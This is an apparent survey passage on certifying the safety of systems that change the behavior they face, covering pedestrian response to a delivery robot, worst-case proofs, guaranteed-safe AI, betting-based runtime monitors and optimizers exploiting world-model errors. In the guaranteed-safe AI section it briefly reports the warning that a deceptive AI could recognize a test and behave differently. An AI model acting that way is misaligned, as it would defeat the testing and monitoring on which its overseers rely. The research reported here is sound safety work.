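### When people respond slowly

The methods so far assume that each policy creates its distribution at once and would create the same one if deployed again later, but people often need time to adjust. In *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025) model each person's state as a function of their previous state, the current decision and a fixed personal characteristic. If the decision stays the same, the population approaches a steady state, and each step shrinks the remaining distance by at least a constant factor.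 Designers care about the steady state but can sample from it only if they wait long enough.

Suppose that each day the pedestrians make a tenth of their remaining adjustment to the robot's new policy. After one day with a clearance of 0.997 meters, they stray only 2 centimeters further. Designers who resample then get a new clearance of 1.017 meters. The change is so small that they may conclude the clearance has converged and stop resampling. Over the following weeks people finish adjusting, and the failure rate climbs to 18.7%. To see 99% of the adjustment, the designers would have to wait 44 days in each round, and during the first round the failure rate would climb to about 20%.

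If designers never stop updating, the delay in pedestrians' response helps them. With 299 new pedestrians and a new clearance every day, the robot almost keeps up with the change in behavior. Its average failure rate is 2.3% on the first day and falls below 1% after two weeks. A slow response is therefore dangerous mainly when designers take a small step as proof that the response is over.

He and colleagues combine resampling with an estimate of how the steady state depends on the decision, so their algorithm can anticipate the population's response and aim for an optimal decision. It needs only this sensitivity, which engineers can sometimes learn from data, and not a full model of the population. But the algorithm minimizes an average cost and does not enforce a safety constraint along the way. The main analysis also assumes that the population has only one steady state for each decision.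 That assumption fails if a bad first deployment teaches people a lasting habit, because going back to the old clearance will not bring back the old distribution.

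## Fourth position: rely on worst-case proof or live monitoring instead

Supporters of the first three positions try to repair the scenario certificate. Supporters of the fourth argue that a safety claim should not be based on a sampled certificate once the system can change which scenarios it encounters. They rely instead on a proof that covers every behavior in a stated set, or on a monitor that checks for failures while the system runs.

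*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for AI systems in general. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. They may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume the distribution will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create situations that nobody has seen before. They also warn that a deceptive system could recognize a test and behave differently in it, and that attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs.

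Larger samples don't solve these problems. The robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that "more samples do not correct model bias." Sampling also requires much more data when failures must be very rare. According to *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), robots and vehicles often need failure rates below one in a million. The delivery robot's rule would require about three million pedestrians to certify that rate with 95% confidence. Even then, a total variation distance of 0.001% between the sampled and deployed distributions could make the true failure rate eleven times the certified rate.

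### Proofs that need no distribution

Robust control replaces the distribution with a set. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a system's next state depends on its current state, the controller's command and a disturbance, which can take any value in a bounded set D. A state is safe if some controller can keep the system out of failure states, such as collisions, forever, whichever disturbances from D occur. The proof does not use the probability of any disturbance, so a policy can't invalidate it by making some disturbances more common.

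Engineers can find the safe states by solving a game backward. They start with the failure states and add every state from which an opponent who controls the disturbance can force a failure, whatever the robot does. They repeat this until no more states qualify, and the remaining states are safe. *DualShield* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a car among human drivers. The opponent is another driver who can react to everything the car does, so the safe set covers the worst reaction the car could provoke.

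Suppose that failure for the delivery robot now means touching someone while it is moving. The robot travels at 1.5 meters per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 3 meters per second every second, so it needs 0.7 seconds and 0.675 meters to stop. If nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second, a person covers at most 1.4 meters in that time. A robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 2.08 meters will always stop before anyone can reach it, provided that its sensors detect everyone in time. This guarantee doesn't depend on κ or require the designers to observe any pedestrians. Even the prankster can't make the robot hit anyone, but can still stop the deliveries by standing in front of it.

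### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs to AI systems, an approach they call guaranteed-safe AI. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

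The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are at Levels 1 to 3, and automated searches for failures are at Levels 4 and 5. A Level 6 method would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and a Level 8 method also bounds how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. At Level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which means that the true probability never exceeds it. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least Level 8.

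A scenario certificate doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because its upper bound can be false with probability β. A more important difference is that the probability in guaranteed-safe AI comes from a model whose assumptions people can inspect, while in a scenario certificate it comes from a sample of past cases.

The model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to represent its own uncertainty and, where possible, to include too many outcomes rather than too few. In their simple example, the model is wrong with probability at most η at each of n steps, so a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−η)ⁿ. With η = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an η of about 0.001%. The limit on η must also hold wherever the new policy takes the system, even if an optimizer exploits the model's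 errors.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them, as in robust control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but calls them difficult to construct. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that writing a correct specification is also error-prone.

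The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a program on this approach. The program moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal proof because AI had advanced faster than expected (Ammann, 2026, *Safeguarded AI*). It now focuses first on cybersecurity, where proofs mostly concern software rather than the behavior of pedestrians. An earlier US military program provides good evidence that proofs can work there, since its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

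### The set must contain what the policy provokes

A worst-case guarantee can fail as badly as a certificate for the wrong distribution if designers choose the wrong set of behaviors to cover. Suppose they watch pedestrians before deployment, see nobody stray more than 1 meter, and prove that a 1-meter clearance is safe for every stray between 0 and 1 meter. The proof is correct, but with κ = 0.2, the deployed robot still fails 20% of the time because some pedestrians now stray more than 1 meter.

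One solution is to let the set depend on the decision. If strays lie between 0 and 1 + κx, the smallest safe clearance is again 1.25 meters. A fixed set has to allow for every clearance the designers might choose. If they are considering clearances up to 2 meters, the set must include strays up to 1.4 meters, so the robot needs a clearance of 1.4 meters. *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) gives another example where a fixed set is more conservative than a decision-dependent one.

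However, such sets can make the computation much harder. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2016) proves that robust linear problems, which computers can normally solve efficiently, become NP-complete when the limits of the set vary linearly with the decision. Computer scientists doubt that efficient algorithms exist for NP-complete problems. The designers also need to know κ or a limit on it, as in the second position.

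Physical limits avoid the need for κ, since no policy can make people run faster than humanly possible. But these limits are wide. If the robot has to allow for runners at 6 meters per second, it must brake when someone is within about 4.9 meters instead of 2.08, and on a busy pavement it would hardly move. Some quantities have no limit. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) notes that robust control is difficult to apply to normally distributed disturbances, which can take any value. Designers then have to choose a bounded set, and the probability that a disturbance falls outside it again depends on the deployed distribution.

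### The price of caution

*Fuz-RL* (2026) reports a control benchmark in which the worst-case safe set covered only 23.6% of the region the constraints permitted. In dense traffic, worst-case assumptions can leave a car with no feasible plan, according to *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tests a compromise in a simulation where a robot car merges into a roundabout near a human driver. A safety controller takes over when the robot car reaches the edge of the unsafe set. The full worst-case set allows for every maneuver the other car can physically perform. A smaller set leaves out maneuvers that are very unlikely under a model of how drivers respond to the robot, but it grows again when the driver stops following the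 model. Each row averages 20 interactions.

| Driver | Unsafe set | Time steps under the safety controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the robot as modeled | Full worst case | 23.3 | 0 |
| Responds to the robot as modeled | Smaller, with check on the model | 4.7 | 0 |
| Distracted | Full worst case | 42.1 | 0 |
| Distracted | Smaller, with check on the model | 41.7 | 0 |
| Distracted | Smaller, without the check | 11.3 | 25% |

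Most of the improvement came from knowing how drivers respond. When Tian and colleagues used a model that ignored the robot's influence on the driver, the safety controller was active for 24.7 steps, about as many as with the full set. But the smaller set no longer gives a proof for every behavior, because safety now depends on the robot noticing in time that a driver isn't following the model. There were also no collisions in only 20 interactions, so the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

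Worst-case proofs are also hard to compute. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) explains that finding a robot's exact best policy is intractable for high-dimensional continuous actions if a person can see the robot's action and then choose the most harmful response. *Towards provable probabilistic safety* says that the time needed to verify an AI model may grow exponentially with its size, and favors proving that failures are sufficiently rare. Engineers can approximate the safe set with a learned function, but *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) notes that the result is not a certified safe set. Scenario optimization and conformal prediction provide the correction, according to the paper, so the safety claim again depends on sampling.

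### Testing by betting

The other branch of this position is to monitor the failure rate during use. If designers simply retest the record until something looks wrong, they will get too many false alarms, because even a safe system can look bad by chance at each check. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this by using testing by betting, a statistical method in which an imaginary gambler bets that the failure rate is above the permitted level ε.

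1. The gambler starts with a score of 1.
2. Before each encounter, the gambler chooses a bet λ between 0 and 1/ε, using only past results.
3. After the encounter, the gambler multiplies the score by 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it did not.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/γ, where γ is the chance of a false alarm that the designers accept.

If the chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds ε, no bet makes a profit on average. Suppose the gambler quits as soon as the score reaches 1/γ. Quitting can't make an unprofitable game profitable, so the average final score is at most 1, and at most a fraction γ of gamblers ever reach 1/γ. This limit holds however long the system runs and however often the designers check the score. The argument does not assume independent encounters or a fixed distribution, so it still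 holds when people react to the robot.

For the delivery robot, let ε be 1% and γ be 5%, so that the alarm sounds at a score of 20. With λ = 4, a failure multiplies the score by 4.96 and a safe encounter multiplies it by 0.96. Suppose that the robot fails in the fourth, ninth and thirteenth encounters:

| Encounter | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Safe | 0.88 |
| 4 | Failure | 4.39 |
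| 5–8 | Safe | 3.73 |
| 9 | Failure | 18.5 |
| 10–12 | Safe | 16.4 |
| 13 | Failure | 81.1 (alarm) |

This is typical for a robot with a clearance of 0.997 meters, which fails 20.3% of the time. On average the alarm sounds after about 13 encounters, usually at the second or third failure. Under the third position, the designers would have waited for 299 encounters and about 61 failures before changing the clearance.

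Small violations take much longer to detect. If the robot fails 2% of the time, the score tends to shrink with λ = 4, so the gambler has to bet less. With λ = 1, which is close to the best choice for that failure rate, the alarm goes off after roughly 800 encounters, including about 16 failures. Designers don't know the failure rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues set λ from the mean and variance of past results.

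Changes that come late are also harder to detect. After 100 safe encounters with λ = 4, the score has fallen to 0.017, so it takes at least five failures instead of two to raise the alarm. Using only a window of recent results speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely.

Timans and colleagues tested the method on a classifier given increasingly unfamiliar images, on satellite photographs from different years, and on data from a deteriorating ship turbine. A running average of the errors raised too many false alarms. On the satellite and turbine data, the betting score reacted fastest among the methods that limit false alarms. The model itself did not cause the shift in any of these tests.

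### Which shifts new weights can repair

The designers cannot learn from an alarm how to repair the system. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study gates that let an AI system act only when its output seems reliable. Their certificates typically require at least 90% of the outputs that pass the gate to be correct. They tested what happens after a shift on five models that sort users' requests by intent, with 30 repetitions for each model.

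One kind of shift changes the mix of requests. When requests that the system was not built to handle rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the outputs that passed the old gate were correct. Importance weights can correct for this. If such requests made up 6.25% of the calibration data, each would get a weight of 30/6.25, or 4.8. With exact weights, 93.5% of the outputs that passed were correct, but the gate passed outputs for only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it passed outputs for 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of those outputs were correct.

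In the other kind of shift, the requests stay the same but some answers that used to be right become wrong. The researchers simulated this by turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors. Weights based on the inputs can't help because the inputs haven't changed, so every weight is 1. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with new labels brought the share of correct outputs to 91.3%, but the gate answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, none of the repetitions produced a certificate.

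The delivery robot has the second kind of problem. If more children started using the street, the designers could give more weight to the children they had already observed. But when the same people stray 20 centimeters further, reweighting can't account for those who stray more than 1 meter, because the old observations include no one who strayed that far.

Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that labeled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. It detected a 2.5% shift of the second kind within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs, apparently 17 of 150. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels by then. The shift would have added two or three errors to those labels, which is hard to tell from chance. A betting score would not need a fixed schedule of checks, but it would have the same shortage of labels.

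### When an alarm comes too late

The false-alarm limit protects designers from stopping a safe system. For an unsafe one, Timans and colleagues prove that the alarm will eventually sound if the failure rate stays above ε, but they can't bound the harm done before then without further assumptions about the shift.

The absence of an alarm is not a certificate either. To get a certificate, the gambler can bet on the opposite claim, that the failure rate is at most 1%. With the largest possible bet, each safe encounter multiplies the score by 1/0.99 and a failure reduces it to zero. The score then reaches 20 after 299 safe encounters, the same number as in the original certificate. But Timans and colleagues point out that this kind of result applies to future encounters only if the distribution stays the same.

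Two or three failures may be an acceptable way to learn that the clearance is too small if each only makes someone step aside, but not if a failure can kill someone. When the permitted rate is one in a million, a single failure can be enough to raise the alarm, but the accident has already happened by then. A scenario certificate also permits some failures, but when its assumptions hold, the designers know the limit before they expose anyone to the system and can decide not to deploy it.

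A monitor can also look for warning signs of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking during use whether the world model still fits, and switching to a backup system if it does not. The backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state, since turning off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Ammann describes a similar combination of main controller, monitor and backup, with a certificate for all three together.

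But *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* cautions that a backup controller is useful only within the conditions for which engineers have verified it. Suppose the delivery robot's proof assumes that people approach at no more than 2 meters per second, and its monitor detects someone running toward it at 6. If the runner is already less than 4.9 meters away, braking no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time.

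## Whether the environment's response can be known before deployment

The first three positions depend on how strongly people respond to the robot. They would be easier to defend if the designers could work out κ from the pedestrians they have already watched.

### Two worlds with the same data

Observations made before a clearance is in force cannot show how pedestrians will respond to it, however many pedestrians are observed. Without a clearance, a pedestrian strays ξ₀ whatever κ is, so the observations have the same probabilities when κ = 0 as when κ = 0.2. Any method that uses only these observations is therefore equally likely to certify a given clearance in both cases. If it certifies 0.997 meters 95% of the time when κ = 0, it also does so 95% of the time when κ = 0.2, where the failure rate is 20.3% instead of 0.33%.

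A cautious method could choose a clearance that keeps the failure rate to 1% in both worlds, which takes at least 1.2375 meters. But the same observations are consistent with κ = 0.5, which requires 1.98 meters, and with κ = 0.9, which requires 9.9 meters. If κ is 1, every clearance fails. A method whose certificates must be right with 95% confidence for every possible κ can therefore issue one at most 5% of the time.

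Observations at a second clearance only narrow the possibilities. If the designers have watched people at 0 and at 0.5 meters, they can calculate the average response between those two values, but people might respond much more strongly beyond 0.5 meters. For any clearance they haven't tried, the designers have to either test it or make an assumption about how people will respond.

### What physics can supply

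Physical laws provide some of the constants the second position requires. In the safety-radius method, engineers can calculate the vehicle's constant from its equations. The pedestrian's constants could also be calculated, but only because the pedestrian was simulated and followed a known rule.

Physical limits on how real people move can support a worst-case proof, but designers can't infer from them how much people's behavior will change when the robot's clearance widens by a centimeter. Someone who cuts in front of the robot only when the gap looks big enough may respond to that extra centimeter by moving a meter at an ordinary walking pace.

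### Learning the response from past decisions

Many companies have records of what happened under different past decisions. *Solving contextual chance-constrained programming under decision-dependent uncertainty* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to estimate whether a new decision will satisfy its constraint. For each candidate decision, the method collects the past cases with a similar decision and similar circumstances. It gives these cases equal weight and requires the constraint to hold in at least a fraction 1−α of them.

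An optimizer can exploit errors in the estimate, so Liu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero for all decisions at once as the number of records grows. This guarantee is weaker than a scenario certificate, which holds for a stated N. The proven bound on the error can also shrink slowly. With the settings from one of their simulations, going from 10,000 records to a million only halves the bound, though the measured errors shrank faster.

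A cruder version for the delivery robot shows how much data a certificate for a stated N would require. Suppose past robots used random clearances between 0 and 2 meters. The designers divide this range into 20 bands of 10 centimeters and look for a band without failures. If they find one, they keep drawing clearances at random from it. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, whichever band they choose, they need 597 encounters in each band, or 11,940 in total. With κ = 0.2, about 3,700 of those encounters would be failures, because the records have to include the narrow clearances.

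Liu and colleagues similarly assume that every combination of decision and circumstances has some minimum probability of appearing in the records. A company that has always avoided risky decisions won't have records of them. It can still apply the method to the range of decisions it has used, but it learns nothing about decisions outside that range.

The method also assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that among cases with the same recorded circumstances, the choice of decision is unrelated to how people would have behaved anyway. Suppose the robot's operators used no clearance at busy times and one meter at quiet times, when everyone strays 20 centimeters less regardless of the robot. With κ = 0.2, the one-meter clearance adds those 20 centimeters back. The recorded strays then have the same distribution under both clearances, and the designers conclude that nobody responds to the robot.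 If they choose one meter for busy times, that clearance fails in 20% of encounters. Recording the time of day would reveal the confounding, but removing it would require the operators to use both clearances at the same times of day.

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues drew past prices at random to avoid confounding. A retailer sets a price and an order quantity, demand depends on the price, and the profit must reach a target with a required probability. With 10,000 records, the method's decisions met the profit target 92% to 98% of the time. Decisions based on fitted regression models met the target only 24% to 29% of the time, even where the requirement was 90%. Demand in the simulated market varies much more at high prices, but the regression approach assumed the same spread of errors at every price, which probably explains much of the gap. Assuming the wrong form for a response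 can therefore lead to decisions that often miss their target, even when the data are plentiful and clean.

A second test used a month of sales records from the Chinese retailer JD.com, where nobody had randomized the prices. For 14 products, the method's decisions were much more profitable than the company's own, but they met the profit target only 86% to 88% of the time, short of the required 90% and slightly less often than the company's decisions did. Liu and colleagues seem to have scored both sets of decisions with a demand model fitted to the sales records, so any confounding in the records would distort the scores as well.

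### Hedging against a wrong response map

Designers who have a rough response map can also prepare for its errors. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from the distribution that an imperfect map predicts for each decision and surround it with a set of plausible alternatives. Their algorithm builds this set around the prediction for the current decision, finds the decision with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in the set, and repeats. For some losses, this is equivalent to penalizing large parameters. The penalty adds curvature to the loss, so the iteration still converges when the environment responds somewhat more strongly.

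They tested this on simulated credit scoring, where applicants alter their features to look less risky. Each of 50 trials used 200 training cases and about 3,600 test cases. Hedging made little difference when applicants responded weakly, but the hedged model consistently did better than ordinary retraining when they responded strongly. If the response was too strong, hedged retraining also diverged. The same response rule apparently generated both the training and the test data, so the experiment is better evidence that hedging helps with small samples than that it protects against a wrong response map. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* adds experiments in revenue management and portfolio choice, and reports gains over existing methods there too.

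The robot's designers would still have to decide how large a set to hedge against. If they believe κ is 0.1 and allow for strays 12.5 centimeters longer than predicted, they get a clearance of about 1.25 meters, which is enough if κ is really 0.2. If κ is really 0.5, they would have to allow for 80 centimeters. Their observations at zero clearance are equally consistent with 0.2 and 0.5.

### How strongly deployed systems move people

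The best-measured response comes from online search. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a platform's performative power as how much, on average, it can change its users' behavior through its own choices. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured part of this power with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results. Over five months, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked on it fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

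The probability of a single event changed by 19 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two click distributions is at least 0.19. The delivery robot with κ = 0.2 causes a shift of about that size. A certificate based on clicks under one ranking could be badly wrong under another.

Randomization rules out the kind of confounding that can affect sales records, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues still assume that a rearranged page doesn't change how a person behaves in later searches. To make this plausible, they kept the changes small enough that volunteers in a test round didn't seem to notice them. The experiment therefore measures only the immediate response, not what would happen if users learned to distrust the top result or if websites changed their content to suit a new ranking. For this reason, they present their figure as a lower bound.

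They found that whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. This also matters for the third position, because a search engine that ranked results only by clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. Resampling can settle quickly in such a setting, but the fixed point it reaches depends on where it began.

Measurements of driving are harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from Waymo's driverless cars to compare 706 occasions when a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 when one cut in front of another human driver.

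| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers left the Waymo car about two meters less room, but they also left it very small gaps less often. A certificate based on human traffic would therefore be too optimistic if the safety constraint is a gap of at least 10 meters, and too cautious if it is 5 meters. The average response is not enough to predict even whether a failure rate will rise or fall. The drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were also typically going about 7 kilometers per hour faster than it, so the gap was usually growing.

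This comparison is observational, and the two groups differ in more than the type of car behind. It also doesn't measure the response map that the robot's designers need, because it compares driverless cars with human drivers, not the same driverless car at different following distances. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least two meters. That buffer would be a new policy, and drivers may respond to the larger gap by cutting in more often.

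Smaller studies of drivers mostly find that people take advantage of cautious cars. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around automated vehicles. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that other drivers cut off their cautious taxis.

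Studies disagree on whether pedestrians become more or less cautious around automated vehicles. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) found no consensus among earlier experiments. In one, people felt less comfortable crossing in front of a car that seemed to drive itself, while in two others they crossed much as usual. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a survey in which 493 people more strongly intended to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles, but stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that pedestrians yield more often to automated vehicles, but a learned model generated the encounters behind that result.

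### What a small trial can reveal

The designers can also measure the response by trying two clearances and comparing the average strays. The estimate is more precise when the clearances are farther apart. With 299 pedestrians at each clearance, a difference of 10 centimeters gives κ to within about 0.46, which is too imprecise to be useful if κ is 0.2. A difference of one meter gives κ to within 0.05. To get the same precision from the 10-centimeter difference, the designers would need about 30,000 pedestrians at each clearance.

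In the robot example, a large step need not be dangerous. Pedestrians with κ = 0.2 stray at most 1.4 meters when the clearance is 2 meters and 1.6 meters when it is 3 meters, so the trial causes no failures. Resampling caused 78 in its first four deployments. If the designers assume κ = 0.25 after the trial as a safety margin, they arrive at a clearance of 1.33 meters, only 8 centimeters wider than necessary.

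The calculation assumes that people respond at 1.33 meters as they do at 2 and 3. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians feel crowded when a robot comes within 1.5 meters, and step into its path to make it stop. None of them would do so in a trial at 2 and 3 meters, but the robot would then fail at least 5% of the time in service. Testing more pedestrians at those two clearances would not reveal the problem, because the trial data would be the same whether or not the threshold existed. The designers could approach the final clearance in small steps and stop at the first sign of trouble, but they would discover the threshold only after pedestrians began stepping into the robot's path.

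Safeguards can also change what a trial measures. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle that sometimes refused to give way. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and a person on board could stop it at once. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. The operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would not have been so aggressive without that safeguard. Soni and Fox also fitted a model of how much time pedestrians would give up to avoid a collision. The best fit was three seconds, far less than people would give up in real traffic. They suggest that the participants were mainly protecting their personal space.

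Other reactions appear only when a system becomes common. In a town of 10,000 people, almost all of the 299 pedestrians in a trial with one robot are meeting it for the first time. A fleet of 100 robots with 300 encounters each per day meets the average resident three times a day. If people need ten encounters to learn that the robot always gives way, most of the town will know within a week, but hardly anyone will have learned it during the trial. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic analysis that predicts people will exploit this behavior at scale, because if an automated car always yields, everyone around it does best by going first.

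### What evidence would favor each position

The first position requires a response rule that predicts behavior under policies that were not used to fit it. The robot's designers could estimate κ at 2 and 3 meters, publish a forecast for 1.5 meters, and test it at several sites. Engineers can often make and test such forecasts for machines, but none of the traffic studies described here attempts this for people.

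The second position can work with a poorer model, but it needs evidence that the response stays below a stated limit in different places. Research on search engines provides a little of this evidence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks in the British market when a result dropped two ranks. Pedestrian studies disagree about the direction of the response, so they can't yet support a narrow limit.

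Resampling is most attractive where people respond quickly and failures do little harm. Search rankings come close to this, since a poor ranking wastes only a few clicks and the engine can randomize every query. Designers should still start from several different rankings to check whether they all lead to the same fixed point. To resample for vehicles, designers would need evidence that failures in the early rounds are harmless.

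A trial can miss thresholds and learned exploitation, which is a reason to prefer worst-case limits and monitoring. A useful test would measure the gaps that drivers leave for driverless cars on the same streets over several years, as those cars become more common. If the gaps kept shrinking, a limit from an early trial would soon be out of date, but if they leveled off, designers would have a much better basis for a bound.

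## Whether a certificate from a learned world model survives optimization

When a trial on the street could hurt someone, designers can first test a policy in a learned world model, which can generate a million encounters for a policy that nobody has tried. The simulated draws can be independent, but the certificate then holds only for the model's distribution. To extend it to the street, the designers have to bound the model's error at the policy they chose. Optimization tends to make that error much larger than the average error.

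### How a search finds the model's errors

Suppose the delivery robot's designers have 100 candidate policies, and each would fail in 10% of real encounters. Their world model predicts this rate correctly for most policies, but each policy has an independent 3% chance of showing no failures in the model. The predicted failure rates are off by only 0.3 percentage points on average, so the model looks good.

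The designers run each of 100 candidate policies through 757 simulated encounters and pick one that never fails. Even allowing for the choice among 100, this certifies with 95% confidence that the chosen policy fails at most 1% of the time in the model. But a policy has practically no chance of passing unless its failures don't appear in the model. The chance that there is at least one such policy is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If there is one, the prediction for the chosen policy is off by 10 percentage points, more than 30 times the average error.

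Simulating more encounters would only reinforce the mistake, because the model's errors are the same in every draw. The sample size of 757 accounts for random variation in the draws, which fresh draws would correct.

The result also depends on the candidates the optimizer chooses from. If 20 of the 100 candidates never fail, about 22 will pass, and a designer who picks one of these at random gets an unsafe policy only about 10% of the time. But if the unsafe policies are faster because they keep less distance from people, an optimizer that looks for the fastest policy will choose an unsafe one whenever one passes, which happens 91% of the time.

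A model may also miss only some of a policy's failures. If it reproduces a fraction s of them and adds no false ones, a simulated failure rate of at most 1% means a real rate of at most 1%/s. This bound is 2% when s is one half, but it becomes useless as s approaches zero, and the optimizer favors policies with small s.

Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. If policies may change their rule from one time step to the next, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The paper proves a similar result for other large sets of policies, and shows that a model may still be exploitable when the choice is restricted to a short list of policies. These theorems show that a wrong ranking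 exists, but not how much harm it does or whether an optimizer will find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by the largest gap between simulated and real performance across policies. In the example, that gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 0.3.

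### The *World Models* experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with a task from the video game Doom, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next, including whether the agent dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions and tested it in the real game. A temperature setting controls how random the predictions are.

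| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired. The controller survived nearly every imagined game, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play. In other early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the model's internal state, which made the model's errors easier to exploit.

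A higher temperature makes the model's errors harder to exploit, and at 1.15 the controller solved the real task. But the score in the model fell with every increase in temperature, so a designer without scores from the real game would have chosen 0.10. Even at 1.15, the scores varied so much that many real games probably ended before step 750.

### Testing policies that were trained elsewhere

Much of the recent evidence for world models comes from fixed policies that developers trained without using the model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras will show as it moves. They ran eight versions of a robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the model and on real robots. The model ranked the versions accurately,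 but its predicted success rates were too low. For the strongest version, tested with new objects, backgrounds and distractions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The study used more than 1,600 real trials.

The simulator also helped find dangerous behavior. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it, and the researchers then reproduced this with real props. The simulated rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

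Other studies report similar correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. However, its model received each policy's sequence of actions, apparently from the real session, so errors in the predicted video couldn't change how the policy acted. *PlayWorld* (2026) let policies react to the predicted video and found a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy.

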